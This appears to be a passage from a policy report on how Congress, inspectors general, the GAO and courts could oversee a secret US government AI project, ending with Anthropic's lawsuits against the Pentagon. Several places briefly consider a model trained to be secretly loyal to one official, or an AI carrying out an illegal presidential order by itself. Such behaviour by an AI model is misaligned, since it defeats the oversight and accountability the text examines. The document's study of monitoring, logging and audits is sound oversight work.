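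O'Keefe also wants to give Congress its own experts, in a body he provisionally calls the Congressional AI Research Office. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995. The new office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. Cleared employees would examine classified proposals on secure computers, check the quality of other people's tests and sometimes run their own. Members of Congress could try a prototype themselves. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this work, because the center is part of the executive branch.

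This office could be useful even if Congress never adopted the ban. A senator who had tried the project's model and had a trusted engineer to consult would ask much better questions in a secret briefing. But members would need the right to bring that engineer with them, which the laws on restricted briefings don't guarantee.

### What the testing exemption leaves open

O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test AI for protected uses without permission, because otherwise they would have no well-specified system to propose. He would also have Congress fund prototypes generously so that companies take part despite the risk of rejection. He recognizes that officials could abuse the exemption to get around the ban, but calls carefully defining testing and development "a manageable legislative drafting task".

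Requiring congressional approval would be harder to manage for a frontier project than for an agency buying a commercial product. Training a model is development, so the project could work for years before it needed approval to use one. By then, a few officials might control the most capable system in the country, and they would still have it even if Congress refused to let federal investigators use it.

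Tests can also produce results that officials could use. To find out whether a system could detect tax fraud, an agency would probably want to run it on real tax returns. If the test produced a list of 4,000 suspects that included several senators, officials would have the list even if Congress later rejected the system. The law could require tests to use invented or very old data where possible, forbid anyone to act on the results, and make the project delete the results. It could also limit how many people a trial covers, because a trial covering half the country would amount to deployment.

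O'Keefe's tentative list omits some dangerous uses. The president's staff could ask the model how to win an election or divide the opposition in Congress, and engineers could use it to build its successor. Congress could add these uses to the list, but a rule about political advice inside the White House would be very hard to enforce. O'Keefe's procedure would work better alongside a body like the Hastings-Woodhouse board, which would vote before training began.

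### Gridlock and the veto

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a polarized Congress would handle these decisions badly and leave the government without useful technology. He answers that an automated executive branch would be disastrous without more aggressive oversight, and that Congress has handled details before. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and today's Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases. But a troop count is much easier to check than an AI system's loyalties. O'Keefe also admits that more resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

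Gridlock would protect the president's freedom to use AI as he liked until the ban became law, and would have the opposite effect afterward. Democrats would need Republican help to override a veto of the ban, even with the 259 or more House seats that Lau and colleagues counted by 1 December. Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describes hearings and investigations as Democrats' fallback if he vetoed major bills.

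Once the ban was in force, gridlock would help keep it in force. Forty-one senators could use a filibuster to block any deployment, including some that most voters would want, such as a system that finds evidence a prosecutor has wrongly withheld from defendants. A president whose party had 60 senators, or who could get the filibuster abolished, would have much less trouble getting deployments approved. Agencies would have a strong incentive to avoid the ban by describing everything as narrow AI or a test.

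If Congress approved a system and later discovered abuse, it would need a new law to withdraw permission, and the president could veto that law too. Expiry dates should probably be standard for approvals, although O'Keefe treats them as an option for particularly risky cases. If every approval lasted two years, the president would need consent from each new Congress, and a hostile majority could end the deployment by refusing to vote.

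### The proposals for an AI committee

Many committees share responsibility for AI, and several members want one committee to bring the work together. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in early September 2026 to discuss a select committee if their party won the House, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying it would "complement, not displace" existing committees, but his letter didn't specify its members or detailed powers.

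The Democrats' victory in November made these proposals more realistic. Senator John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to create a select committee. Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favored a joint select committee. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) called such a committee the best chance for action on AI that automates AI research. Gallego was still campaigning for a Senate committee in late November, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

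The people who would lose jurisdiction were less keen. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the finance committee, wanted to "see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders didn't immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee until January, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, Jeffries hadn't ruled out a select committee as of October, but Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer hadn't said whether he supported a select committee.

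By early December, neither chamber had created such a committee. The House could still create one in the rules package it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). This would take only a simple majority and no presidential signature. A Senate or joint committee would be harder to create because opponents can filibuster a Senate resolution.

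Existing committees won't have to wait for this decision. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. Under the House oversight committee's recent rules, its chair can issue them almost alone. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to respond quickly to AI incidents, but a caucus can't compel anyone to testify.

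Rivalry between committees can also keep informed members out of interviews. In late November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chair had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's leaders about how advanced chips had reached China. Hendrix and Jackson quote him arguing that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it especially well placed to question them. An AI committee that shared members with the armed services and intelligence committees could avoid some of these disputes.

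A new committee wouldn't automatically receive the most secret reports. Section 119 sends them to the defense committees, and a House resolution can't amend a statute. Congress addressed this problem in 1946 by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy by law and requiring the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. An AI committee could get the same right through the annual defense policy act, which presidents are reluctant to veto because so much else depends on it. Trump did veto one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

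## Whether inspectors general and auditors can stay independent

Congress would get most of its information about a secret AI project from the people running it. Inspectors general could check that information, but they are part of the executive branch they investigate. The secretary of defense can stop some of their audits, and the president can dismiss the inspectors general of the large departments.

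### What the Inspector General Act provides

The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets inspectors general open audits and investigations into their agency's programs, read its records and subpoena documents from contractors. The agency's head supervises them in a general way but normally can't prevent an audit. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, and they can send an urgent report on a particularly serious problem to the agency's head, who must pass it to Congress within seven days.

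The Pentagon's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses. Title 5 of the U.S. Code excludes federal employees from this power and requires the inspector general to notify the attorney general a week before using it. If a contractor trained a model to obey one official, the inspector general could force the contractor's engineers to testify, but not the official who instructed them.

Senior officials can refuse to cooperate with inspectors general. In 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office examined how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share the timing of air strikes in Yemen. He declined an interview, didn't hand over his phone and sent a one-page statement after four months, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*, an opinion piece that quotes the report. Hegseth's office had a transcript of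 the chat from the White House but wouldn't share it, because the Pentagon hadn't created it. Officials could give the same reason for withholding White House records of conversations with an AI model, even if the Pentagon ran the model. The inspector general's office still found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy, but he called the report a "total exoneration" and kept his job.

Inspectors general can't make an agency act on what they find. Pentagon auditors examined Advana, a data platform that draws on 437 systems and belongs to the department's chief AI office. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses* reported that 26 of 29 users with special privileges had received access without accurate and complete request forms, and that the office had no effective way to monitor who was using the platform. The office rejected 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations, and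 the auditors could only ask for further comments within 30 days. Advana isn't a frontier model, but anyone investigating capture would first need to know who had used the system and whether they had permission.

### When a secretary can stop an audit

Section 408 of title 5 puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the defense secretary's direct control when an audit needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can forbid the inspector general to begin or finish such an audit, see the information, or issue a subpoena if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell several congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them his reasons.

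Model weights and records of a cyber operation would easily fit the final category. The secretary could block an inquiry into his own use of a model without anyone else's agreement. Congress would learn that he had blocked something but might wait two months for an explanation.

The energy secretary has a narrower power. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the secretary can't stop a whole audit but can keep the department's inspector general from seeing intelligence, nuclear safeguards information and Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to inform Congress. A list of people who used a model for political research wouldn't normally be in any of these categories. But the department's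 laboratories design nuclear weapons, and a model trained on their data might contain Restricted Data, which would give the secretary grounds to keep auditors away from it.

The intelligence chiefs' powers are closer to the defense secretary's. The director of national intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and the CIA's director can do the same to the CIA's inspector general. Both must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days, so their power is harder to use quietly than the defense secretary's.

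Formally blocking an audit gives Congress a good idea of where to look, so a cautious secretary might avoid doing it. An inspector general who expected trouble might never open the audit, and then nobody would have to notify Congress.

### How a classified complaint reaches Congress

Inspectors general often learn about abuse from employees. A 1998 law gives intelligence staff and contractors a way to report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. They file a complaint with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it doesn't, the person who filed it can still go to the committees, but must first get instructions from the agency head on how to contact them securely.

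Those instructions can take a long time. In May 2025 an intelligence employee accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of restricting a highly classified report for political reasons. The employee also claimed that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided the complaint would be urgent if true. After receiving new evidence in June, she found that the first allegation didn't appear credible and that she couldn't assess the second, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026).

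The employee still had the right to go to the committees. The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's staff for instructions at least once a month. In September her acting general counsel blamed the delay on "complexity in classification". In December Gabbard said nobody had told her about the request, and White House lawyers were considering whether they could withhold the material under executive privilege, according to The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard’s Whistleblower Case Just Got a Whole Lot Worse for Her*.

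A few congressional leaders read the complaint in February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it. The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, attributed the delay to classification problems, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes. The Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee agreed that the complaint wasn't credible. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he couldn't judge it because it was heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. When the employee's lawyer offered to brief lawmakers, Gabbard's general counsel warned the lawyer that he and his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified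 complaint with Congress* (2026).

This complaint may have been weak, and a credible one would have been subject to the seven-day deadline. But an inspector general might be unable to assess many complaints about AI. If an engineer claimed that a model was secretly loyal to one official, an office without the tools to test the model couldn't tell whether the claim was credible. The engineer would then need instructions from the agency's head, who might be the official in question. For a project run by the director of national intelligence, the agency's head would now be Jay Clayton, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

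Engineers outside the intelligence agencies may have an easier route to Congress. Federal law protects civil servants who tell Congress about wrongdoing even when the information is classified, as long as an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. But this protection covers only federal employees, and contractors would probably do much of the engineering. A charter could give everyone on the project the same protection, and let them go straight to a committee's cleared staff if instructions didn't arrive within, say, two weeks.

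### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that only two cabinet-department inspectors general kept their jobs. The White House sent everyone it dismissed the same two-sentence email, giving "changing priorities" as the reason. Their agencies then cut off their access to offices, computers and networks.

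After Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress tried to prevent a repeat by passing a reform in 2022. It requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general, according to Law & Crime. Trump gave neither when he dismissed inspectors general in January 2025. Eight of them sued in February, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's former inspector general.

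Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had violated the act, writing "That much is obvious", but she refused to reinstate the officials because they hadn't shown that losing their jobs caused the irreparable harm needed for an injunction. If she had reinstated them, Trump could still have given Congress proper notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

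Reyes put the remaining claims on hold until the Supreme Court decided a separate dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The president won that dispute in mid-2026. On 20 July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The officials have asked for back pay and could still receive it.

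If a president obeys the notice rule, Congress has a month to find out what the inspector general was investigating and whether that explains the dismissal. Under Reyes's reasoning, a president who ignores the rule risks little more than an order to pay lost wages. By the time a court issues that order, the inspector general has lost access to the project's records.

An office can continue its work after its inspector general is dismissed. Steven Stebbins, who ran the Pentagon's office after Storch, opened and completed the Signal evaluation as acting inspector general. The 2022 reform normally limits acting appointments to people who already work for inspectors general, so a president usually can't bring in a political ally without Senate confirmation.

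### The people in these posts now

Platte Moring, whom Trump nominated, became the Pentagon's inspector general on 22 December 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Pentagon*. Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general since October 2025, is a former aide to Gabbard. Teri Donaldson's term at the Energy Department ended on the day of the mass dismissals, according to *List of Department of Energy appointments by Donald Trump*, and it isn't clear who has permanently replaced her. The department's inspector general's office has kept working and in 2026 published a *Semiannual Report to Congress* covering the six months to March.

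There are signs of weaker oversight, though the new inspectors general aren't necessarily partisan. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that Cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The 43-day shutdown in the later period probably explains part of the decline. Katz and Alms also describe a clearer conflict of interest at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary.

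Officials can also put pressure on inspectors general through complaint procedures and funding. In the autumn of 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of the Pentagon's complaint system, which he said people had turned into a weapon. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers from both parties warned such moves would discourage whistleblowers and weaken the watchdogs' offices.

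In a memo on 20 November 2026, Moring's office announced a politically awkward audit of whether Pentagon awards to companies had followed the law, including rules against improper influence. Democrats had asked for the audit after the Washington Post reported that firms with ties to Trump's sons had secured $3.2 billion from the Pentagon. RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026) quotes the memo as including "super intelligence" among the industries the audit will cover.

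The audit will be an early test of Moring's independence, but it covers how companies won money, not what officials do with the AI they buy. According to the memo, the office also has limited resources. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* lists the main challenges for the department that the office named in October. They range from fraud to deterring China, and AI isn't one of them.

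### An auditor outside the executive branch

The GAO works for Congress. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, to a single 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove the comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a reason such as neglect of duty. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so Congress couldn't let the comptroller general veto a training run.

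The head of the GAO can criticize a cabinet secretary without risking dismissal. In June 2026 the GAO published an audit of Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons. He had ordered the office cut from 126 civilian positions to 30, although the number had recovered to 45 by September 2025. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify any case of this. If the Pentagon bought AI systems by the same route, many might reach commanders before any independent tester had examined them.

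The GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them. But it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so a president who wanted to keep the GAO away from an AI project could try to run it as an intelligence program. The White House can also withhold some internal records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's work.

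### A special inspector general for the project

Congress has also created inspectors general for single programs. In 2008 it established the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which could audit spending by the Pentagon, the State Department and the Agency for International Development. The law barred officials at all three from blocking SIGAR's audits, so the defense secretary couldn't stop them, although he can stop audits by the Pentagon's own inspector general. SIGAR reported to Congress quarterly and closed in early 2026.

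This arrangement would suit an AI project whose computers belonged to the Energy Department but whose users worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. A single auditor could trace a request from the official who made it to the AI model that answered it. Congress could try to extend the auditor's authority to White House staff who used the model, though a president would probably object on constitutional grounds.

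SIGAR also had weaknesses that a new office might share. The president appointed its head and could dismiss him. In 2022 the State Department and the Agency for International Development withheld information from SIGAR, arguing that some of the aid it was asking about wasn't reconstruction. The managers of an AI project could make a similar argument about any use of the model that the charter didn't mention. Congress could weaken that argument by giving the auditor authority over every copy of the model and every system derived from it, whichever agency paid for them.

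### Clearances, skills and logs

Many auditors at the GAO and the larger inspector general offices already have top secret clearances, but the managers of a special access program could still take months to give them access. A charter could put a fixed number of the auditor's staff on the access list from the first day and require whoever removes one of them to give Congress a reason.

Technical skill would be harder to secure. The Advana auditors compared access forms with written rules, which takes care but not much knowledge of machine learning. Finding a hidden loyalty would require engineers who can inspect a model's weights and training data, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. The GAO is probably ahead, since it set up a science and technology team in 2019 and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. A special inspector general could hire specialists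 for this one project, but would need permission from Congress to pay them well. People on loan from AI companies would be easier to find, but they might be lenient with a future employer.

All these auditors would need the project to log who used the model and what it produced. An inspector general's right to see records is of little use if the project never creates them, or if an official can run a copy of the weights on a computer that keeps no log. Congress could require every authorized computer to send its log to the auditor automatically, so that nobody in the project could delete an entry later. The project's own audit team could read the logs sooner, but its members would work for the managers they were checking.

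The GAO is the hardest of these auditors for a president to remove, while a special inspector general could have better access to secret work. A charter could combine these advantages by requiring the special inspector general to store a copy of the logs with the GAO. If the president then dismissed the inspector general, the GAO would still have the evidence. The president would probably resist giving the GAO, which works for Congress, a permanent record of secret operations. So Congress might have to let the GAO hold the logs in encrypted form and open them only after a dismissal or a request from both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees.

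## Whether courts can review the project's decisions

A judge can order officials to stop, whereas auditors can only report what they find. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that American forces would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He returned them at once.

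Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills, is the best precedent for expecting judges to restrain a president's AI project. The case took less than eight weeks. But Truman had announced the seizure on radio and television, and the owners knew exactly what he had taken. People harmed by a secret project would rarely know as much about what had been done to them.

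### How much depends on Congress

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* than on the main opinion. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight" where his power is uncertain. When he acts against Congress's will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can act lawfully only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit. Jackson put Truman in this last category because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

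If Congress authorized an AI project, judges would presume that it was lawful. A challenger would have to show that officials had gone beyond the authorization or violated someone's constitutional rights. A broad authorization would make the project harder to challenge. The 2024 commission's proposal was so broad that a judge would have had few limits to enforce.

If Congress ignored the project, the president would probably claim that an older law, most likely the Defense Production Act, already authorized it. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers said the procedure was too slow for the steel crisis, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The current Act would provide much better support for ordering chips than for seizing a company's model weights. Congress's silence can also help a president. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court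 let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. A president who directed AI companies for years without objection from Congress could make the same argument.

Suppose instead that a charter forbids large training runs without the board's consent, and the president orders one anyway. His lawyers would have to argue that Congress can't restrict him, probably because he commands the armed forces. Presidents seldom win such cases, although in 2015 the Court let a president disregard a law about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments. The argument from military command would be stronger for a battlefield system than for a model that searches tax records, because Congress plainly has the power to protect those records.

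### Finding someone with an injury

A judge won't consider any of this until a plaintiff shows standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that widened surveillance of foreigners abroad. They often talked to people the government was likely to monitor, and some said they had to travel abroad to speak in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to. The Court also wouldn't count the money they had spent to avoid surveillance they only feared as an injury.

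An opposition candidate who suspected that officials had run her tax returns through the project's model would have the same problem. In *Clapper*, the government's lawyers told the Court that prosecutors would notify defendants before using evidence from the surveillance, so somebody would be able to challenge the law. Prosecutors weren't giving that notice, and didn't start until late 2013. Even if prosecutors always notified defendants, that wouldn't help the candidate if officials only wanted damaging information about her and never prosecuted her.

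Congress can't let everyone sue, because the Constitution requires an injury, and paying taxes towards the project would almost never count as one. But Congress can help injured people find out what happened. For example, a charter could require the project to tell people when it had searched their records, after a delay if an investigation was still open.

Members of Congress have trouble suing too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual items in spending bills after signing them. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, because any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole and not on them personally. A year later the Court struck down the same law in a suit by New York City and other parties that stood to lose money.

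A whole chamber of Congress has a better chance of being allowed to sue than individual members do. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed the House to sue over the money moved to the border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the administration changed and the dispute ended. House committees have also sued to enforce subpoenas, but this can be very slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. The Democratic majority that takes over the House in January could vote to bring such a suit about an AI project, but the project might train several new models before anyone testified.

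Congress could try giving a few members a personal right to the project's records. An old law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from agencies. In 2020 an appeals court held that members who were denied the information could sue, but the members later dropped the case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling. A similar right in the project's charter would let members of the minority party sue without the majority's approval, if judges accepted that being denied the records was an injury they could sue over.

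### Evidence the government can withhold

A plaintiff with an obvious injury may still be unable to prove who caused it. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal. The Court required the head of the department to claim the state secrets privilege personally but allowed judges to uphold a claim without reading the document if the circumstances showed a reasonable danger to security. The report, which the government declassified decades later, contained almost nothing about the secret equipment but described faults in the plane's maintenance.

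Even well-known facts can be privileged. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA site. European judges had already found that the site was in Poland. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, because confirmation from the CIA's own contractors could harm the agency's relations with foreign intelligence services. A newspaper report that officials had used the project's model against a candidate might therefore not help the candidate much in court, because the government could still refuse to confirm it.

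The state secrets privilege can end a case, for example when the government can't defend itself without revealing secrets. A project's managers could plausibly claim that a defense would require revealing secret model weights or details of a cyber operation. They could less plausibly claim this about a list of searches for an opponent's name. A judge who didn't examine the evidence might not be able to tell which of these the government was withholding.

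Congress could write a different rule for the project, but the rule would have to be explicit. The day after *Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court ruled that a surveillance law letting judges review some evidence in private had not displaced the state secrets privilege, partly because the law didn't mention it. The project's charter could name the privilege and require a judge to read the disputed records before deciding whether a case can continue.

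### Deference and narrow orders

Judges are also reluctant to question the executive's predictions about security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the reasons for denying a worker a security clearance. If an engineer on a secret AI project objected to an order, the project's managers could remove him by revoking his clearance, and he would struggle to get anyone to review their reasons.

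A plaintiff who wins may get an order that protects no one else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably lack authority to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who aren't part of the case. Judges can give the plaintiffs complete relief but generally no more. If a candidate sued to keep officials from searching her tax records and won, they might still be free to search everyone else's. She could ask to sue on behalf of a whole class of people, but she would first have to show that their cases were alike.

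This limit matters less for decisions that can't be reversed for one plaintiff without affecting others. If a private lab proved that the project was using chips that officials had illegally taken from it, a judge could order the project to return them, even if that stopped a training run. The Court in *CASA* also didn't decide whether judges can still cancel an unlawful agency action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on challenging agencies. But the president isn't an agency under that Act, so it might not cover a model run from the White House.

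Officials could also disobey a court order. A judge can fine or jail people for contempt, but the marshals who enforce court orders belong to the Justice Department, and the president can pardon criminal contempt.

### Prosecuting a president afterward

The threat of prison might deter misuse that no court could stop in time. The Supreme Court weakened this threat for presidents in *Trump v. United States* (2024). A former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, such as the pardon. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and a prosecutor can overcome that presumption only by showing that the charge wouldn't intrude on the executive branch's authority. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

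If a president asked the project's model how to win re-election, he would probably be acting as a candidate, and a prosecutor could argue that the act was unofficial. Ordering the military to use the model against supposed domestic enemies would be much closer to his official powers. The Court also barred judges from considering a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, although a corrupt motive often distinguishes capture from lawful use. Prosecutors generally can't use evidence of immune acts to prove other charges either, so the project's logs might be inadmissible in a trial that depended on them.

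The ruling doesn't prevent people from suing to stop an unlawful program, and it doesn't protect the president's subordinates, who could still face prosecution unless he pardoned them. But if an AI system carried out the president's illegal order by itself, the president, who has immunity, might be the only person who had knowingly broken the law.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon is the best recent test of how judges treat disputes over military AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where she explained her final ruling on 27 August. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it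 won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would mean treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

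Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The Pentagon's only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, signed on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic had already been in court for ten days when it received the written determination on 19 March, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

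Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth used two laws. Its case in California concerned section 3252 of title 10, which covers sensitive military computer systems. Its petition to the D.C. Circuit concerned section 4713 of title 41, a broader purchasing law. In both, the company claimed that officials had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded their legal authority.

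### What Judge Lin decided

Lin granted a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026). She also rejected as "Orwellian" the notion that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. The injunction stopped officials from carrying out the directives, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

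In August the judge made the result permanent, and she didn't defer to the government merely because it invoked national security. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. The day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which seems inconsistent with viewing Anthropic as a saboteur.

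Lin also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before imposing the penalties. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Lin counted this as a violation. A reporting duty can therefore help a plaintiff in court even when Congress ignores the reports, which is a good reason to write several such duties into a charter.

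Anthropic lost its one argument based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products. It mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing, and Judge Lin found that this didn't show he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The company won with more ordinary claims about its speech, its right to a fair hearing and the limits of a particular law. People challenging an AI project would probably do better with claims like these than with a general argument about presidential power.

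Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier controls lawful uses of its technology. He agreed with her that an appeal to national security can't end judicial review. His concern about reliability is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying from another supplier, which Lin never stopped it from doing.

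### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction but didn't ask for an emergency order suspending it, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal while the D.C. Circuit considered the other case. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

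Two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The two laws differ in an important way. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

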